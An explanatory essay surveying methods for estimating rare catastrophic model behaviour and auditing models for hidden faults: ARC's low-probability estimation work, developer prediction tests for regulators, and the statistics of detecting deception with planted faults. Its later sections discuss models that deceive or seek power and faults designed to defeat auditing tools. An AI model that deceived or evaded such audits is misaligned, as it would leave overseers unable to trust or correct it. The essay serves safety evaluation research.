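The Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims for good estimates instead of proofs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a model M, a distribution D of inputs x, and a detector C that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise. The probability of catastrophe is the average of C(M(x)) over D. If researchers could estimate this probability well, they could train the model to reduce it, but random sampling is far too slow when catastrophes are rare.

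ARC gives an example of how knowledge of structure could help. Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ trials, but about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately. This calculation depends nearly entirely on the conditions being independent. If the second and third always hold when the first does, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

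ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same compute. The algorithm has to be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must work from the network's structure and never extrapolate from inputs it has checked to inputs it hasn't. If a network returns 1 on all of 100 random inputs, sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm that starts with an estimate of 0, and finds no structural reason to revise it for the other inputs, counts only those 100 and gives 100 divided by the number of possible inputs.

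ARC's explanations are meant for algorithms and may be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. ARC therefore gives up the human understanding that most interpretability research aims for. To prevent an explanation from only stating the final answer, ARC requires it to support accurate estimates for randomly chosen questions about the network.

For rare events, matching the accuracy of random sampling is not enough. With N samples, the typical error in estimating a small probability p is √(p/N). If p is one in a million and N is 10,000, this is 0.00001, or ten times p. Always guessing zero gives an error of only p, which is ten times smaller. In general, guessing zero is more accurate than sampling whenever p is below 1/N. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that the absolute error of this trivial estimate is so small that a real method will struggle to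 beat it. ARC hopes that an algorithm that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling when the network is trained, because trained networks have so much structure.

In May 2026, ARC researchers showed how to estimate the average output of a network with random weights without running any inputs through it. The algorithm in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) takes the weights of a particular simple, fully connected network and approximates how its activations are distributed in each layer, beginning with their averages and how they vary together. With 256 neurons per layer and equal compute, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for four.

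They then estimated the probability that an output exceeds a high threshold. With about as much compute as 5,695 samples take, the algorithm's typical error was below 30% of the true probability, even for events with a probability of about two in a million. Ruling out such an event by direct testing would take about 1.5 million trials in which it never occurred. The algorithm outperformed every alternative they tried down to probabilities nearly 100 times lower.

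These results are relevant to a safety claim because they concern relative error on rare events. But the networks were untrained, and their inputs were random numbers with a known distribution. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions of the method did worse than sampling at this width. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this is because the algorithm has good guarantees only for random weights.

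Earlier experiments with other methods had mixed results. Methods that used a model's internals beat naive sampling, according to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*. But an ARC researcher who answered the forum question *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper* stressed that the method based on ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline.

A network's algorithm might be impossible to recover from its weights once training is finished, so ARC plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. Michael Winer of ARC writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step. ARC has also spent little time on real-world inputs, or on defining the behaviour that training should reward.

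David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, raises a related objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. The procedure that builds the explanation has limited compute, so it needs a way to select which parts of the model's behaviour to explain. He considers this selection crucial, extremely hard and unsolved. It matters especially for rare failures, because a procedure that prioritises the parts with the largest average error will leave these failures until last.

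### Asking developers to predict test results

A more modest proposal needs no theory of explanations. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, written for the research organisation GovAI, suggests checking whether developers can predict how their own test results will generalise. He describes how this might work if developers needed a licence to release certain high-risk models:

1. The developer submits a model and the results of its own tests.
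2. The regulator writes further tests of the same general kind but with more varied inputs. If the first tests covered some chemical weapons, for example, the new ones might cover others.
3. The regulator describes the new tests in detail and prevents the developer from running them.
4. The developer predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each task.
5. The regulator compares the predictions with the actual results.

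If the developer is right only about half the time, it probably doesn't know how its results generalise. The regulator might then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release.

Guessing scores 50% only if both answers are equally common. If the model succeeds at 2% of the dangerous tasks, a developer who always predicts failure is right 98% of the time. The control group Chan suggests would deal with this. Its members would know only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute, and the developer would have to predict more accurately than they do.

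Chan also notes that underestimating a dangerous ability may be worse than overestimating it, but that a heavier penalty for underestimates encourages false alarms. If the penalty is ten points for an underestimate and one for an overestimate, the developer does best by answering "yes" whenever it thinks the chance of success is above one in eleven. To counter this, Chan suggests grading the developer's reasoning as well as its answers, and penalising developers who consistently overestimate.

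He is unsure that such tests are worth running, since a developer could skip the predictions and run more tests of the model instead. The tests are also open to Hubinger's objection that success on tasks people can test may not carry over to tasks they can't. Passing is evidence about interpretability only if the developer's explanations improved its predictions, and in the CHIVE experiments, tools for reading activations did not improve predictions.

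### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Explanations need much less accuracy to support the claim that a model has a fault than to support the claim that it has none. In the auditing game with a planted motive, agents with an NLA but no training data succeeded in at most 15% of attempts. Suppose that a similar tool detects 15% of faulty models and raises a false alarm for 1% of sound ones, and that researchers initially put the chance of a fault at 10%. That chance rises to more than 60% if the tool reports a fault, but falls only to about 9% if it doesn't.

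Researchers can also check a positive finding by other means, as Anthropic advises for its NLAs. Greenblatt made the same distinction in the 2023 debate. He thought successful interpretability could provide extremely good evidence of deception by leading researchers to prompts on which a model tries to take power. Such a prompt would be evidence on its own, no matter how little of the model the explanation covered.

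He was much more doubtful about evidence that a model is not deceptive. If an explanation covers only part of the model, the deception could be in the rest. Even a complete explanation would be a huge program, and its parts might combine in ways that nobody foresaw. He therefore thought it unlikely that such evidence would ever shift his odds by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold shift would lower a 10% chance of deception to about 1%.

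Roger Dearnaley, a reader of the debate, was more hopeful. He argued that if at least 1% of a model's circuits took part in the deception, examining several hundred random circuits should normally expose it. This is consistent with the 3/n rule, since a sample of 300 circuits would have a 95% chance of including at least one that took part. But researchers would have to recognise a deceptive circuit when they saw one. If only one circuit in a million took part, they would again have to examine three million.

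A tool with the same false-alarm rate would have to detect about 99% of faults to lower the chance of a fault from 10% to 0.1%. This detection rate differs from the share of loss that Greenblatt wanted an explanation to recover. Researchers can measure the detection rate only on models with known faults, and by the 3/n rule they would have to plant about 300 faults and find every one to show a rate of 99%.

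Planting realistic faults is also difficult. Shlegeris pointed out that faults planted using only simple training methods may be easier to find than natural ones. If any method is allowed, the people planting the faults can design them to defeat the tools, which natural faults might not do. The measured detection rate could be too high in the first case and too low in the second.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that models are currently judged by their outputs, such as accuracy on benchmarks. They want interpretability to play a larger part, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They assess four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. On prediction, they rate SAEs and probes as "maybe" and give failing ratings to attention maps and to models that base their decisions on concepts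 chosen by experts.

One of their examples shows how an explanation could give false assurance. A translation model has a neuron that makes it choose masculine words, and in the model's training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The explanations "fires for men" and "fires for doctors" predict the neuron's activations equally well on such data. Someone who accepted the first could conclude that the model doesn't infer gender from profession. Testing that conclusion would require sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs.

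These proposals don't give developers a threshold to use in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. Turner never set a value for his tolerance, and Chan leaves open what counts as a good prediction. The detection rate on planted faults would be a more useful number to report than an FVE or a simulation score. If a tool finds 90% of planted faults, rarely raises false alarms and finds nothing in the new model, a 10% estimated chance that the model has such a fault falls to about 1%. That figure is reliable only to the extent that the planted faults resemble the ones that matter, but a regulator could inspect the planted faults and ask for harder ones.
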